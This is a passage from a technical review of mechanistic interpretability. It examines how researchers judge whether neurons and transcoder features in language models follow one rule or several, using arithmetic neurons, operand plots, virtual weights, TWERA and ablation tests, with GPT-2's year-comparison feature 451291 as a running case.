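In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) made such grids for individual neurons in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts were addition, subtraction, multiplication and integer division problems, such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. They recorded activations at the equals sign, where the model predicts the answer.

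To find the neurons that matter, one experiment replaced each neuron's activation on one problem with its activation on another and measured how far the answer probabilities moved. Few neurons had a large effect. In Llama 3 8B, the top 200 neurons in each later layer (about 1.5% of the layer) preserved nearly all of the preference for the right answer when the other neurons in those layers were held at their average activations. This gave 3,200 neurons for each operation across 16 layers.

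Many of the grids had a recognisable pattern. The researchers defined five types of simple rule, which they call heuristics:

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The tens digit of the result is 5 |
| Equal numbers | The two numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

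To match a neuron to a rule, the researchers counted the problems that fit the rule. Call this number k. They then took the k problems on which the neuron was most active. If the share of these that fit the rule was at least 0.6, the neuron got the rule's label. For rules about the result, they first multiplied the neuron's activation on each problem by the effect of the neuron's output vector on the correct answer, so a neuron had to promote results in the right range as well as detect them. They chose the 0.6 threshold after estimating by hand how many false matches and missed matches different values produced.

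This procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. To test the labels, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with a given label to zero and ran Llama 3 8B on 100 problems that fitted the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems that fitted, and by less on the others.

Accuracy didn't fall further for two reasons. First, each problem fits several rules, so neurons with other labels still promote the right answer. Second, some neurons miss problems that fit their rule. For example, a neuron for even first numbers stays off for 226 − 68. These misses resemble the blank rows of feature 451291, but they occur in raw neurons, which dictionary training hasn't altered.

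In a second experiment, the researchers took one problem at a time, worked out which rules it fitted and removed the neurons that matched those rules best. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated labels, so the labels describe at least part of what the neurons do. But setting a neuron to zero removes all its roles at once, so these experiments can't show that it has only one role.

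The neurons' output vectors were often less tidy than their grids. Neurons that detect a range of results usually raise numbers in that range, but neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often raise a seemingly random set of numbers. For example, one division neuron fires when the first number ends in 50, but the numbers it raises most include 568, 316 and 773. Nikankin and colleagues think that such neurons mainly pass information to later layers. If 451291 reads at layer 9, some of its pockets could also be side effects of a vector that later layers use for another purpose.

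### One rule with several labels

The procedure checks each rule separately, so a neuron can receive several labels. The paper's appendix shows four randomly chosen neurons for each operation, and at least 11 of these 16 have more than one label. A neuron with several labels is a composite only if the labels describe unrelated conditions, and most of the labels here are closely related. The table shows five of the neurons with several labels and one with a single label.

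| Operation | Labels | How the conditions are related |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Result 240 to 270; result 250 to 300; tens digit of the result is 5 | All three fit sums in the 250s |
| Subtraction | The two numbers are equal; the result is 0 | Each implies the other |
| Multiplication | The first number, the second number and the result are multiples of 13 | A product is a multiple of 13 exactly when one of its factors is |
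| Addition | The first number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5; so does the second | The same property, applied to either number |
| Multiplication | Result 150 to 180; result even | Most products are even anyway |
| Division | Result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 | No obvious relation |

The outputs support this reading for two of the neurons. The ten numbers that the first neuron raises most are 250 to 259, and the ten that the third raises most are all multiples of 13. Each of these neurons follows one rule that the researchers' list of heuristics describes three times.

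The "even" label in the fifth row reflects how common even products are. A product is odd only if both factors are odd, so about three quarters of the multiplication problems have an even result. In a random ranking, about three quarters of the top k would also have an even result, well above 0.6. Almost any multiplication neuron should therefore get this label unless it responds more strongly to odd products. Similarly, one of the division neurons has the label "result from 0 to 100", which fits more than 99% of the division problems.

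The procedure is also poor at detecting real composites. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly when the first number is in the 40s and when it is in the 70s. Both rules fit the same number of problems, and each accounts for about half of the k problems that activate the neuron most strongly. Both scores are about 0.5, so the neuron gets neither label. In general, if two rules about the input numbers fit equally many problems and have none in common, their scores can't add up to more than 1, so they can't both reach 0.6.

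If one trigger is stronger than the other, the neuron may get only one label, because a label can apply even when up to 40% of the neuron's strongest problems break the rule. Composite neurons could therefore be among the 9% without a label or among those with only one, so the number of labels is weak evidence of whether a neuron is composite.

The division neuron in the last row is the best candidate for a composite among the 16. Nikankin and colleagues define its type as promoting several unrelated results, and the pockets of 451291 also seem to fit that description. But they chose the set of results from the neuron's strongest problems, so the label fits partly because of how they chose the set. Only two of the four results, 7 and 8, are among the ten numbers that the neuron's output vector raises most. Results of 1 are also more than twenty times as common as results of 7 in these problems,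 so even a modest effect on 1 could put many problems with that result near the top. The neuron may therefore detect only 7 and 8.

A more direct test would be to set aside every input that fits a neuron's best rule and plot the remaining activations. If they are scattered, the neuron probably follows one rule imperfectly. If they form a second stripe or band, the neuron is a much better candidate for a composite. The matching procedure doesn't include this step, but the grids contain all the data needed for it.

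### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues used the same kind of grid for the features of a CLT. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign. This "operand plot" shows every one of these prompts on which the feature is active, so the researchers could read a rule off the plot without first guessing which rules to test.

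A detailed examination of 36 + 59 showed that the model works along parallel paths. One path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Other paths use rough values of the two numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. Together, these results give 95.

Lookup-table features respond to particular combinations of inputs. They are the intermediate step between features for single numbers and features for sums that the parallelogram constraint requires. One of them, "_6 + _9", is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If it works in either order, its operand plot has 200 isolated points, all of which follow from one rule about last digits.

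Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by reversing the activations of groups of features. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the paths for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact, but the model answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Reversing the "_6 + _9" features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

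These results are good evidence that the two paths exist and do different things. They are weaker evidence about single features, because the researchers changed whole groups of features on one problem, 36 + 59. A feature in one of the groups could have a second role that this problem doesn't involve.

The researchers also report making "numerous mistakes" when they labelled these features from examples of ordinary text alone. For instance, they thought a "_6 + _9" feature detected sums ending in 5, because the numbers that followed it in the texts ended in 5. Both labels fit every text where the feature fires, but only the wrong one implies that it also fires on a problem such as 17 + 28. Of the 10,000 problems, 1,000 have sums ending in 5, but only 200 of those add a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

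They also had trouble telling whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or seemed to because those inputs were common in the texts. The same doubt applies to Goodfire's description of feature 451291 as active before larger numbers in a sequence. That description comes from the feature's strongest examples, and later numbers in a sequence are often larger. To test it, a researcher would need to include decreasing sequences, such as countdowns or lists of years in reverse order.

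### Rules about digits

The apparent number of rules also depends on how a researcher draws the grid. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) suggest that some of the heuristics are really operations on single digits. A neuron that seems to detect results with a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may be responding to a last digit of 4 or 9, and one that seems to detect results from 900 to 999 may be responding to a 9 in the hundreds place.

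They looked for neurons whose activations distinguish between the sums at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 5 in the units place. They then ran one addition problem with some of these neurons' activations copied from another. For example, they ran 347 + 231 (= 578) with the units-digit neurons set to their values for 261 + 512 (= 773). The model answered 573, so only the last digit changed.

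In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the answer exactly as intended for 51% of addition problems at the units digit, 33% at the tens digit and 68.5% at the hundreds digit. The rates for Llama 3 70B were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups of neurons were also large, together making up about 60% of the neurons in an average layer of the 8B model. The swaps are therefore better evidence of how the model divides up the computation than of what any single neuron does.

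The evidence that heuristics are digit operations comes from a small, informal check. Baeumel and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit position in ten layers and plotted their average activation against the digits of the two numbers. Many had clear patterns, and the pattern usually fitted the position. For example, a neuron that responded to even results was in the group for the units digit.

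Some of the earlier heuristics don't fit this account. Whether a number is a multiple of 13 depends on all its digits, and whether it falls between 150 and 180 depends on at least two. Averaging can also make a neuron look cleaner than it is. Suppose a neuron fires only for results in the 900s that end in 3. In a plot against the hundreds digit, averaged over all last digits, it would look like a detector for a 9 in the hundreds place.

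For feature 451291, a digit plot would be easy to make and need no averaging. The start years form a ten-by-ten grid, with a row for each tens digit and a column for each units digit. Blank years that share a last digit would form a column, and a blank decade would form a row. A few isolated blank cells would be harder to explain with a simple rule about digits.

### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

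All these grids come from a single format, and a unit may behave differently in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) the same problems written as symbols, Python code and short stories. They identified the most important neurons in each format and kept those that appeared in all three.

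A model sometimes solved a problem in one format but failed it in another. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama 3 8B, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The shared neurons must therefore carry information about the answer in a form that works across formats. But the experiment copied many neurons' activations at once, so individual neurons could still have different roles in different formats.

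To compare the neurons' roles, Naganna and colleagues used the matching procedure from the bag-of-heuristics study and sorted the labels into families, such as ranges or remainders of the result. They checked whether each shared neuron had the same families in all three formats. In Llama 3 8B, the families matched exactly for 53.9% of the labelled neurons in addition, but for only 20% to 25% in the other three operations. When they shuffled the labels among the neurons, the families matched for about 5% in addition and 1% to 2% in the other operations.

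The agreement looks stronger if partial matches count. On average, 75% of the families a neuron had in either of two formats appeared in both. For multiplication the figure was 76%, but shuffled labels gave 57%. All 733 shared multiplication neurons also received a label, compared with 594 of 784 for addition. We would expect both results if some labels fit nearly every multiplication neuron.

A change of label between formats is also weak evidence of a composite, because a neuron whose score drops from 0.61 to 0.59 loses a label although its behaviour has hardly changed. Comparing the full grids would be more informative, since a neuron with a different trigger in each format should have a visibly different grid in each.

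### When narrow prompts hide a broad rule

A complete grid covers only one kind of prompt, so a broad feature can look narrow on it. Goodfire's feature 349410 may be an example, because it was active for only one start year on the grid but for many different numbers in ordinary text. A feature that follows a single rule can also seem to respond to unrelated things in ordinary text.

Researchers at Anthropic found that the "_6 + _9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic citations. In each case, the model had to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, though a reader might call the feature polysemantic because the texts have little in common on the surface. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the year of publication was 1995. When the researchers replaced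 the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

The operand plot gave the researchers a precise hypothesis, which they could then check against texts unrelated to the original prompts. Had they started from the texts, they would have had to notice that a citation and a table of measurements involve the same sum. For 451291, it would therefore make sense to settle on a rule for the year prompts first, then look for texts that the rule can't explain.

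### What the strongest examples leave out

Checks on ordinary text can also miss a feature's second, weaker trigger if they list only the strongest examples. Ameisen and colleagues mention a feature that is active on "Michael Jordan" but more strongly on the unrelated word "synergy", so a list of its top examples might contain only "synergy". They also note that small activations are often polysemantic, and their displays include examples from the maximum activation down to zero.

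Weaker activations also carry information. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked beyond a neuron's strongest examples, they found several groups of inputs that each made sense on their own. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that a feature's description then depends on which group supplies the top examples. Its method samples from the whole range of activations and groups the samples by which earlier parts of the model caused the feature to fire. This is useful for composites because two texts can look different and still activate a feature in the same way.

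The strongest activations aren't always the cleanest, though. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a neuron whose mid-range activations occur mostly on scientific and technical terms, while its highest occur on a mixture of technology and business, including phrases like "subscription plans". A researcher who discarded all the weaker activations as unreliable would lose this neuron's clearest examples.

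A feature also isn't necessarily composite just because it responds to different kinds of examples at different strengths. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a feature of an image model responds weakly to green courts with painted lines and strongly to tennis balls. The top examples alone would suggest that it detects balls, but the full range suggests that it detects tennis, which is broader but still a single condition.

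*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses a ranking task to test a feature's description over the whole range of activation. A language model reads the description and three texts, one each with low, medium and high activation, and ranks the texts by activation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. A description that covers only the strongest trigger should do badly when the medium example comes from another trigger.

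For feature 451291, a researcher should take these samples only from texts where the feature is active, because CLT features are off on nearly all tokens. A separate group of texts with zero activation can show whether the feature misses cases that its supposed rule covers.

The effect of weak activations depends on their number as well as their size. An activation of 0.1 has a hundredth of the direct effect of an activation of 10, but a thousand of them add up to as much as ten activations of 10. It would help to know how strongly the year prompts activate feature 451291 compared with its maximum in ordinary text. If they reach only a few per cent of that maximum, the year heatmap shows a minor part of what the feature does.

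### Dull causes of empty rows

Some gaps in a grid come from the choice of prompts and have nothing to do with a neuron's rule. Nikankin and colleagues left out every problem whose answer isn't a single token. This removes every subtraction with a negative result, which is almost half of the subtraction grid. It also removes every product above the largest number that the model stores as one token, which is about 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. For operands up to 300, this leaves well over 90% of the multiplication grid empty.

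The same check is worth making for feature 451291, and would take a few minutes with GPT-2's public tokeniser. Goodfire's researchers ran about 100 start years, which suggests they kept at least some of the single-token years that Hanna and colleagues excluded, such as 1700. A famous year such as 1776 might also be a single token even though its neighbours are not. The feature could well be off for such a year simply because the year reaches the final position in an unusual form.

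A unit can also seem inactive because the researcher measured it at the wrong token position. Gemma 2 9B writes numbers one digit at a time, and Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons for the units digit at the position where it predicts the first digit of a three-digit answer. The model doesn't predict the units digit until two tokens later. Goodfire's heatmaps show features only at the final position, so feature 451291 could be active earlier in the sentence even if its row is blank.

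### More rows for feature 451291

If the gaps remain after these checks, the next difficulty is the small number of inputs. Addition with numbers up to 300 gives about 90,000 problems, but the year task varies only one number, so it has about 100 rows. With so few rows, someone who tries enough rules will probably find one that fits the gaps by chance.

A researcher could choose a rule using the prompts about eighteenth-century wars, then test it on the other centuries and nouns in Hanna and colleagues' more varied prompts. The researcher could also shuffle the start years, much as Naganna and colleagues shuffled their labels, to measure how well an equally complicated rule fits by chance.

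If feature 451291 is off for the same two-digit years in every century and with every noun, something about those numbers must cause the gaps. Its activations on the other years could then show whether those years follow one rule or fall into separate groups. If the gaps move when the noun changes, no rule about the start year alone can explain them. They more likely occur because the feature is close to its threshold.

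## Reading connections from the weights and checking them by intervention

All the tests so far depend on which prompts a researcher runs, so they can miss a trigger that nobody thought of. A researcher can use a feature's weights alone to estimate how strongly each token in GPT-2's vocabulary would push it towards firing, including tokens unrelated to years. But the weights show only possible effects on the feature, some of which never occur in real text, so it is also worth changing the feature's activation while the model runs and measuring what happens.

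### What would trigger a feature

The simplest estimate is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector e with a token's embedding vector w:

de-embedding score = e · w

Dunefsky and colleagues introduced this name in 2024 and described a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small whose highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish ones, so the feature probably fires on such names. In GPT-2, the token scores are calculated in the same way as an output profile, but with the encoder in place of the decoder.

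Later features depend less directly on token embeddings, because earlier layers have already processed the text. Their inputs come largely from other features, and virtual weights measure those connections. The formula for them follows from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. One earlier MLP contributes e′ · MLP to a later feature's value before ReLU, where e′ is that feature's encoder vector. If a transcoder imitates the MLP well, this contribution splits into one term for each transcoder feature, with activation z and decoder vector d. Leaving out constant biases,

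e′ · MLP ≈ z₁(e′ · d₁) + z₂(e′ · d₂) + …

Only the activations depend on the input. The split is approximate because it assumes that the transcoder is accurate and that layer normalisation only rescales its input.

An SAE doesn't allow the same split. The connection between an SAE feature before an MLP and one after it passes through the MLP's nonlinearity, so its strength changes with the input. An experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would too. A researcher who suspects that a feature is a composite most needs to know its other possible triggers.

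In the year task, the start year reaches the final position through attention heads. One head's contribution to a later feature is

attention weight × (Mᵀe′) · x_s

where M is the fixed matrix that the head applies to whatever it moves, and x_s is the residual stream at the start year. The vector Mᵀe′ doesn't depend on the prompt, and a researcher can compute de-embedding scores for it as if it were an encoder. The attention weight does depend on the prompt, and this method takes it as given without explaining it.

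Dunefsky and colleagues tested the approach on nine features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They tried to infer what each feature responded to without reading any text, using weights and the activations of other features on its strongest examples. They were right about five features, mostly right about two and wrong about two. One wrong guess was that a feature fired on biology as a subject of study, when it also fired on chemistry, psychology and economics. The other described many of a feature's strongest examples correctly, but many of the weaker ones were quite different. In both cases the researchers had started from a few strong examples, and doing so could also make someone miss the second trigger of a composite.

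The weights can also suggest triggers that don't work, so each one needs testing on text. For one feature, the connected tokens included "caught" and "captured", so the researchers guessed that it fired on any past-tense synonym of "to catch". But it fired only on forms of "caught", and far more strongly in "He was caught" (19.97) than in "He caught the ball" (0.81). When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, these activations became 16.45 and 9.00, so the transcoders lost much of the distinction.

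### Year features in a transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues also applied the method to the year task, using a transcoder for MLP 10 with 24,576 features. They ranked the features by how much each feature's activation varied across their 100 prompts. On a single prompt, the important MLP 10 features received their input mainly through one attention head in layer 9, which agrees with the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found.

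To estimate which start years would trigger an MLP 10 feature, the researchers found the ten first-layer features with the strongest fixed connections to it through that head. They computed each feature's de-embedding score for every two-digit token, then added up the scores, weighted by connection strength. Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens for these first-layer features, even though the search was not restricted to numbers. Because only 100 of the model's tokens are two-digit numbers, this is good evidence that the method finds real triggers.

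The three features that varied most would count as clean on this task. Each responds to a range of start years, raising the output scores for later years and lowering them for earlier ones. Adding up several of these features gives a rough version of greater-than. They look much more regular than feature 451291, perhaps because Dunefsky and colleagues didn't select their features from a single prompt. But three features are a small sample, and the plots don't show where each feature switches off, because the researchers rescaled and shifted the de-embedding scores to fit them on a graph.

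They then kept only the top features, set the rest to zero and measured the model's performance. They did the same with the neurons of MLP 10. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, made performance drop sharply. This feature raises all the two-digit years by about the same amount, so its output profile is much flatter than those of the top three.

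The researchers suggest that this flat profile might explain the harm, but it can't be the whole explanation. They calculated probabilities over the 100 two-digit tokens only, so adding the same amount to all 100 logits would leave the score unchanged. The harm could come from small differences within the profile, from normalisation or from the feature's effects on layer 11. Some of the features they had set to zero may normally cancel the harm.

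Whatever makes feature 5315 unhelpful, it may not be a composite. Its outputs on this task form one obvious set, the two-digit years. A feature that fired wherever a two-digit number was due and raised the scores of all such numbers would be clean, but it wouldn't help the model choose between them. We can't be sure that 5315 is clean, because nobody has reported what triggers it in ordinary text. Its effect on accuracy doesn't settle the question either, since a composite feature could just as easily help with the task.

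A researcher with Goodfire's weights could apply the same calculation to feature 451291, computing a score for each start year through the attention heads and comparing the scores with the blank rows. If the scores dipped at the blank years, the gaps would come from how the encoder responds to those years. If the scores were smooth, uneven attention or a later processing step would be a more likely cause. Scores for the rest of the vocabulary might also reveal a trigger unrelated to years.

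### Virtual weights and interference

To find every feature that could activate 451291, a researcher would compute its virtual weights with all earlier features. In a CLT, the weight from a source feature at layer ℓ to a target at layer m includes every decoder vector written before the target reads:

V = e_target · (d_ℓ + d_(ℓ+1) + … + d_(m−1))

This covers only the direct path within one token position. Paths through attention heads or through other features need separate calculations.

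Many virtual weights are misleading because of interference. Features share the residual stream, and their vectors can't all be perpendicular. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04. But Goodfire's CLT has 589,824 features, and among that many random directions, the one best aligned with a given encoder would have a similarity of about 0.17. Two features can therefore have a sizeable connection by chance. If they are never active together, that connection has no effect on the model.

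Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its largest virtual weights were to features with no clear relation to games. They also sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens for pairs that were active together. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never fired on the same token. Some of those pairs may fire together in text outside the sample, but a large weight is still poor evidence of a working connection. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such misleading weights a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general. Anthropic studied attribution graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid them.

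Interference can make a feature look like a composite when it isn't one. A feature whose largest virtual weights came from features for the 1720s, butter and Norwegian rivers would seem to have three unrelated triggers. But two of those weights might be large only because the features' directions happen to overlap.

One remedy is to take account of how often features fire together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting each token in proportion to the target's activation:

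TWERA = V × E[a_source × a_target] / E[a_target]

E stands for an average over a large collection of text, and TWERA is short for target-weighted expected residual attribution. TWERA removes connections between features that never fire together. When the researchers ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense.

The correction also distorts the picture, as these invented numbers show:

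| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on the target's common trigger | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Strongly active on nearly all text | 0.02 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Active on the target's rare trigger | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Switches the target off | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows the intended correction. In the third row, a feature with almost no connection to the target ranks first only because it is active so often. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in practice, with many extremely small virtual weights receiving high TWERA values. *Circuit Insights* adds that the results depend on the collection of text, so the method no longer relies on weights alone.

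The last two rows matter most for composite features. If a second trigger accounts for only 1% of a feature's total activation, averaging shrinks that trigger's connections to about a hundredth of their strength when the trigger is present. TWERA can also hide the negative connections that create gaps. If absorption caused a blank row for 1756, earlier features specific to that year might keep feature 451291 off. Because those features aren't active at the same time as 451291, their TWERA would be zero. A researcher should therefore also look at the raw weights, especially the large negative ones.

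Another remedy is to include only features active on a small, well-defined task. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept features that fired on at least 10 of their 10,000 problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The same could be done for the year prompts, but it would leave out any trigger of 451291 outside the task, and finding such triggers was the reason for turning to the weights.

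Researchers are still developing these methods. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reads connections between concepts directly from the weights of CLTs for image models. It argues that the alternative, averaging attributions over a large dataset, takes a lot of compute and mostly captures connections that depend on the input.

### How well graphs predict interventions

A connection that looks sensible in the weights may still have little effect when the model runs. Researchers usually check by setting a feature's activation to zero (ablation) or to some other value (steering), then measuring how later features and the output change.

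Ablation is a weaker check than it seems if it measures only direct effects. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention held fixed, an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct connection, because the connection is a fixed vector multiplied by an activation. Removing feature 451291 and measuring the direct change in the logits would reproduce the year heatmap with its signs reversed. A real test has to measure knock-on effects, such as whether suppressing feature A weakens feature B and whether this in turn weakens feature C.

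CLT features make knock-on effects harder to measure because they write to several layers. Part of what a feature writes to layer 10 may duplicate an effect that its output at layer 9 would have caused anyway. Subtracting the feature's output at both layers while the model runs could count that effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with "constrained patching". They choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLP outputs there would be without the feature, and hold them at those values. Layers after the range can respond freely, but the method overwrites knock-on effects within it.

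Feature 451291 would be awkward to test this way. If it reads at layer 9, a range covering all its outputs would include MLPs 9, 10 and 11, leaving no MLP to respond, so the experiment would add little to the heatmap. A range covering only layer 9 would let the last two MLPs respond but leave the feature's other two decoder vectors in place. A researcher should probably report results for several ranges. Alternatively, they could recompute the later CLT features after each change, which captures more knock-on effects but can let errors build up.

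Anthropic's tests suggest that graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the effects on later features. They compared these effects with each graph's "influence" scores, which add up the strengths of all the paths between two features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked the effects perfectly by size. Both measures ignore the direction of an effect, so the correlation doesn't show how often a graph correctly predicts whether one feature strengthens or weakens another.

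*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) did check the signs of connections, using conversations. For the 40 strongest connections between layers in each graph, the predicted sign was right at least 95% of the time. The predicted sizes were less accurate in longer conversations. The signs of weak connections may be less reliable. *DifFRACT* (2026) ran a test similar to Anthropic's on an image generator and found comparable accuracy with single-layer transcoders.

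Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the original model and in its CLT-based replacement, then compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. Their cosine similarity was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) one layer later and fell with each further layer. Errors in size grew even faster than errors in direction. This is less worrying for feature 451291, which has at most two MLPs after it, than for a feature near the start of a model. But these figures are from Anthropic's models, and Goodfire's CLT could do better or worse.

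Steering a single feature can have only a small effect, even when it reverses the feature's activation. In one case, a feature had little effect on the output until Ameisen and colleagues set it to −5 times its normal value. So if removing feature 451291 had only a small effect, that would not mean the feature does nothing. Stronger steering would produce a clearer effect, but it could also push the model into states that never occur in normal use.

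### Testing each part of the active set

None of these experiments was designed to detect composite features. To detect them, a researcher would divide the inputs that activate a feature into groups, one for each suspected trigger, and ablate the feature separately in each group. It would be best to choose the groups before looking at the effects, because a convincing division is easy to find afterwards.

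For each start year s and predicted year t, the total effect T(s, t) is the logit with the feature minus the logit without it. Apart from normalisation, the direct part is a(s) × p(t), as in the year heatmap. The rest comes from later layers:

indirect effect = T(s, t) − a(s) × p(t)

Only this indirect part can show that the model uses the feature differently after different start years. Dividing the total effect by the activation makes the groups comparable. Suppose that a feature fires for the 1720s and the 1760s, and that ablation gives these results:

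| Start years | Activation | Direct effect on 45 and 85 | Total effect on 45 and 85 | Total effect per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1720s | 2 | +0.6, +0.6 | +1.0, +0.6 | +0.5, +0.3 |
| 1760s | 1 | +0.3, +0.3 | −0.1, +0.6 | −0.1, +0.6 |

The feature's direct effect is similar for 45 and 85, but its total effect favours 45 after the 1720s and 85 after the 1760s. The feature could have two triggers that later layers handle separately. A clean feature meaning "a later year comes next" could also produce this table if later layers combined it with the start year, since 45 is a correct answer for a war that began in the 1720s but not for one that began in the 1760s.

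The test therefore needs a comparison, and feature 425104 would be a good choice because its heatmap hardly depends on the start year and it seems to follow one broad rule. If its total effects changed between the two decades in the same way as those of 451291, the change would be little evidence that 451291 is a composite. The evidence would be stronger if the effects of 451291 fell into groups that did not follow the order of the years, such as 1721 and 1768 in one group and 1724 and 1765 in another.

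Identical effects in every group would rule out a set of rules with different consequences, but they wouldn't prove that the feature is clean, because its triggers could still be unrelated.

Nobody seems to have published this test for a numerical feature. In the year task, Dunefsky and colleagues removed large groups of features and averaged the results over all prompts. Nikankin and colleagues' heuristic knock-outs and Anthropic's interventions on 36 + 59 also changed many units at once. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) looks for features that matter for particular years when a model answers factual questions. This could help a researcher choose the groups, but a feature that matters for two different years may do different things for each.

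### Removing one feature in many contexts

The closest experiment so far concerns words rather than numbers. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether removing a feature has the same effect wherever it fires. They used three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features, and examined up to 64 contexts per feature.

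In each context, they ran the model twice, once with the SAE's full reconstruction and once with the reconstruction minus one feature. Using the reconstruction both times kept the SAE's own errors from affecting the comparison. The difference in logits gave one vector per context, and they scaled these vectors to the same length to compare their directions. Removing the feature always changes the reconstruction along the feature's decoder vector, so any variation in the direction of the logit vectors must arise later in the model.

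They studied two kinds of feature. "Value-like" features carry a stable fact, such as the country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features support an operation whose answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. A feature that helps with copying should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so we have no reason to expect it to have a fixed effect.

Few value-like or pointer-like features had a single consistent direction. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 did. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that varied in a few directions or showed some other simple structure, and most of the rest had no clear structure. Of the 239 pointer-like features, counted once for each task, only three had a consistent direction.

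Features without a fixed effect could still matter a great deal. In one word-classification task, removing nine pointer-like features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average. Inconsistent effects also seem too common to be good evidence that a feature is a composite.

Hoang and colleagues also looked for a more relevant pattern, in which a feature's effects fall into several distinct groups, each with its own direction. This might happen if the feature had separate triggers with separate consequences. They required each group to be coherent, to have at least 10% of the fitted weight and to remain stable when they resampled the contexts. Only 12 of the 10,632 value-like features qualified, 11 of them from the same type of SAE. The researchers warn that even these 12 may not be polysemantic, because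 the groups could reflect different prompt templates or token positions.

But the low count doesn't show that composite features are rare. All the contexts for the value-like features came from prompts about cities, so triggers in unrelated kinds of text could not appear.

A researcher could fairly easily adapt this method to feature 451291, using the start years as contexts. GPT-2 has only two layers after layer 9, compared with more than a dozen after layer 12 in Gemma 2 2B, which should leave less room for unrelated variation. If the effects fell into distinct groups, the researcher could repeat the test with other centuries and nouns to see whether the same start years stayed together. They would also need to check that the groups didn't simply follow which answers are correct, as in the example of the 1720s and 1760s.

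## Splitting a mixed unit into parts and scoring how mixed it is

To ablate a feature separately for each suspected trigger, a researcher has to decide which inputs belong to which trigger. Several methods group the inputs automatically by comparing what made a unit fire on each one, and one of these methods replaces the unit with a separate part for each group. Other methods leave the unit whole and score how mixed it is. Both approaches can give wrong results on prompts that contain years, because prompts that look almost identical may activate a feature for different reasons.

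### Grouping inputs by what made the unit fire

Leaving out the bias, a unit's value before its nonlinearity is a sum:

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

Here qⱼ is the activation of an earlier source, and wⱼ is the weight connecting that source to the unit. Each term is one source's contribution to the total. Two inputs can reach the same total through entirely different sources, as we would expect of a unit with unrelated triggers.

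Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, applied this idea to ResNets, a family of image classifiers. For each unit in the second-to-last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and computed the contribution of every unit in the layer below:

contribution of source i = Aᵢ × ∂A/∂Aᵢ

where A is the unit's activation and Aᵢ is the source's. For an active ReLU unit that reads its sources directly, this is simply weight times activation. They then grouped the images with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k groups so that each point lies close to its group's average. Each average defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the nearest one. The network itself doesn't change.

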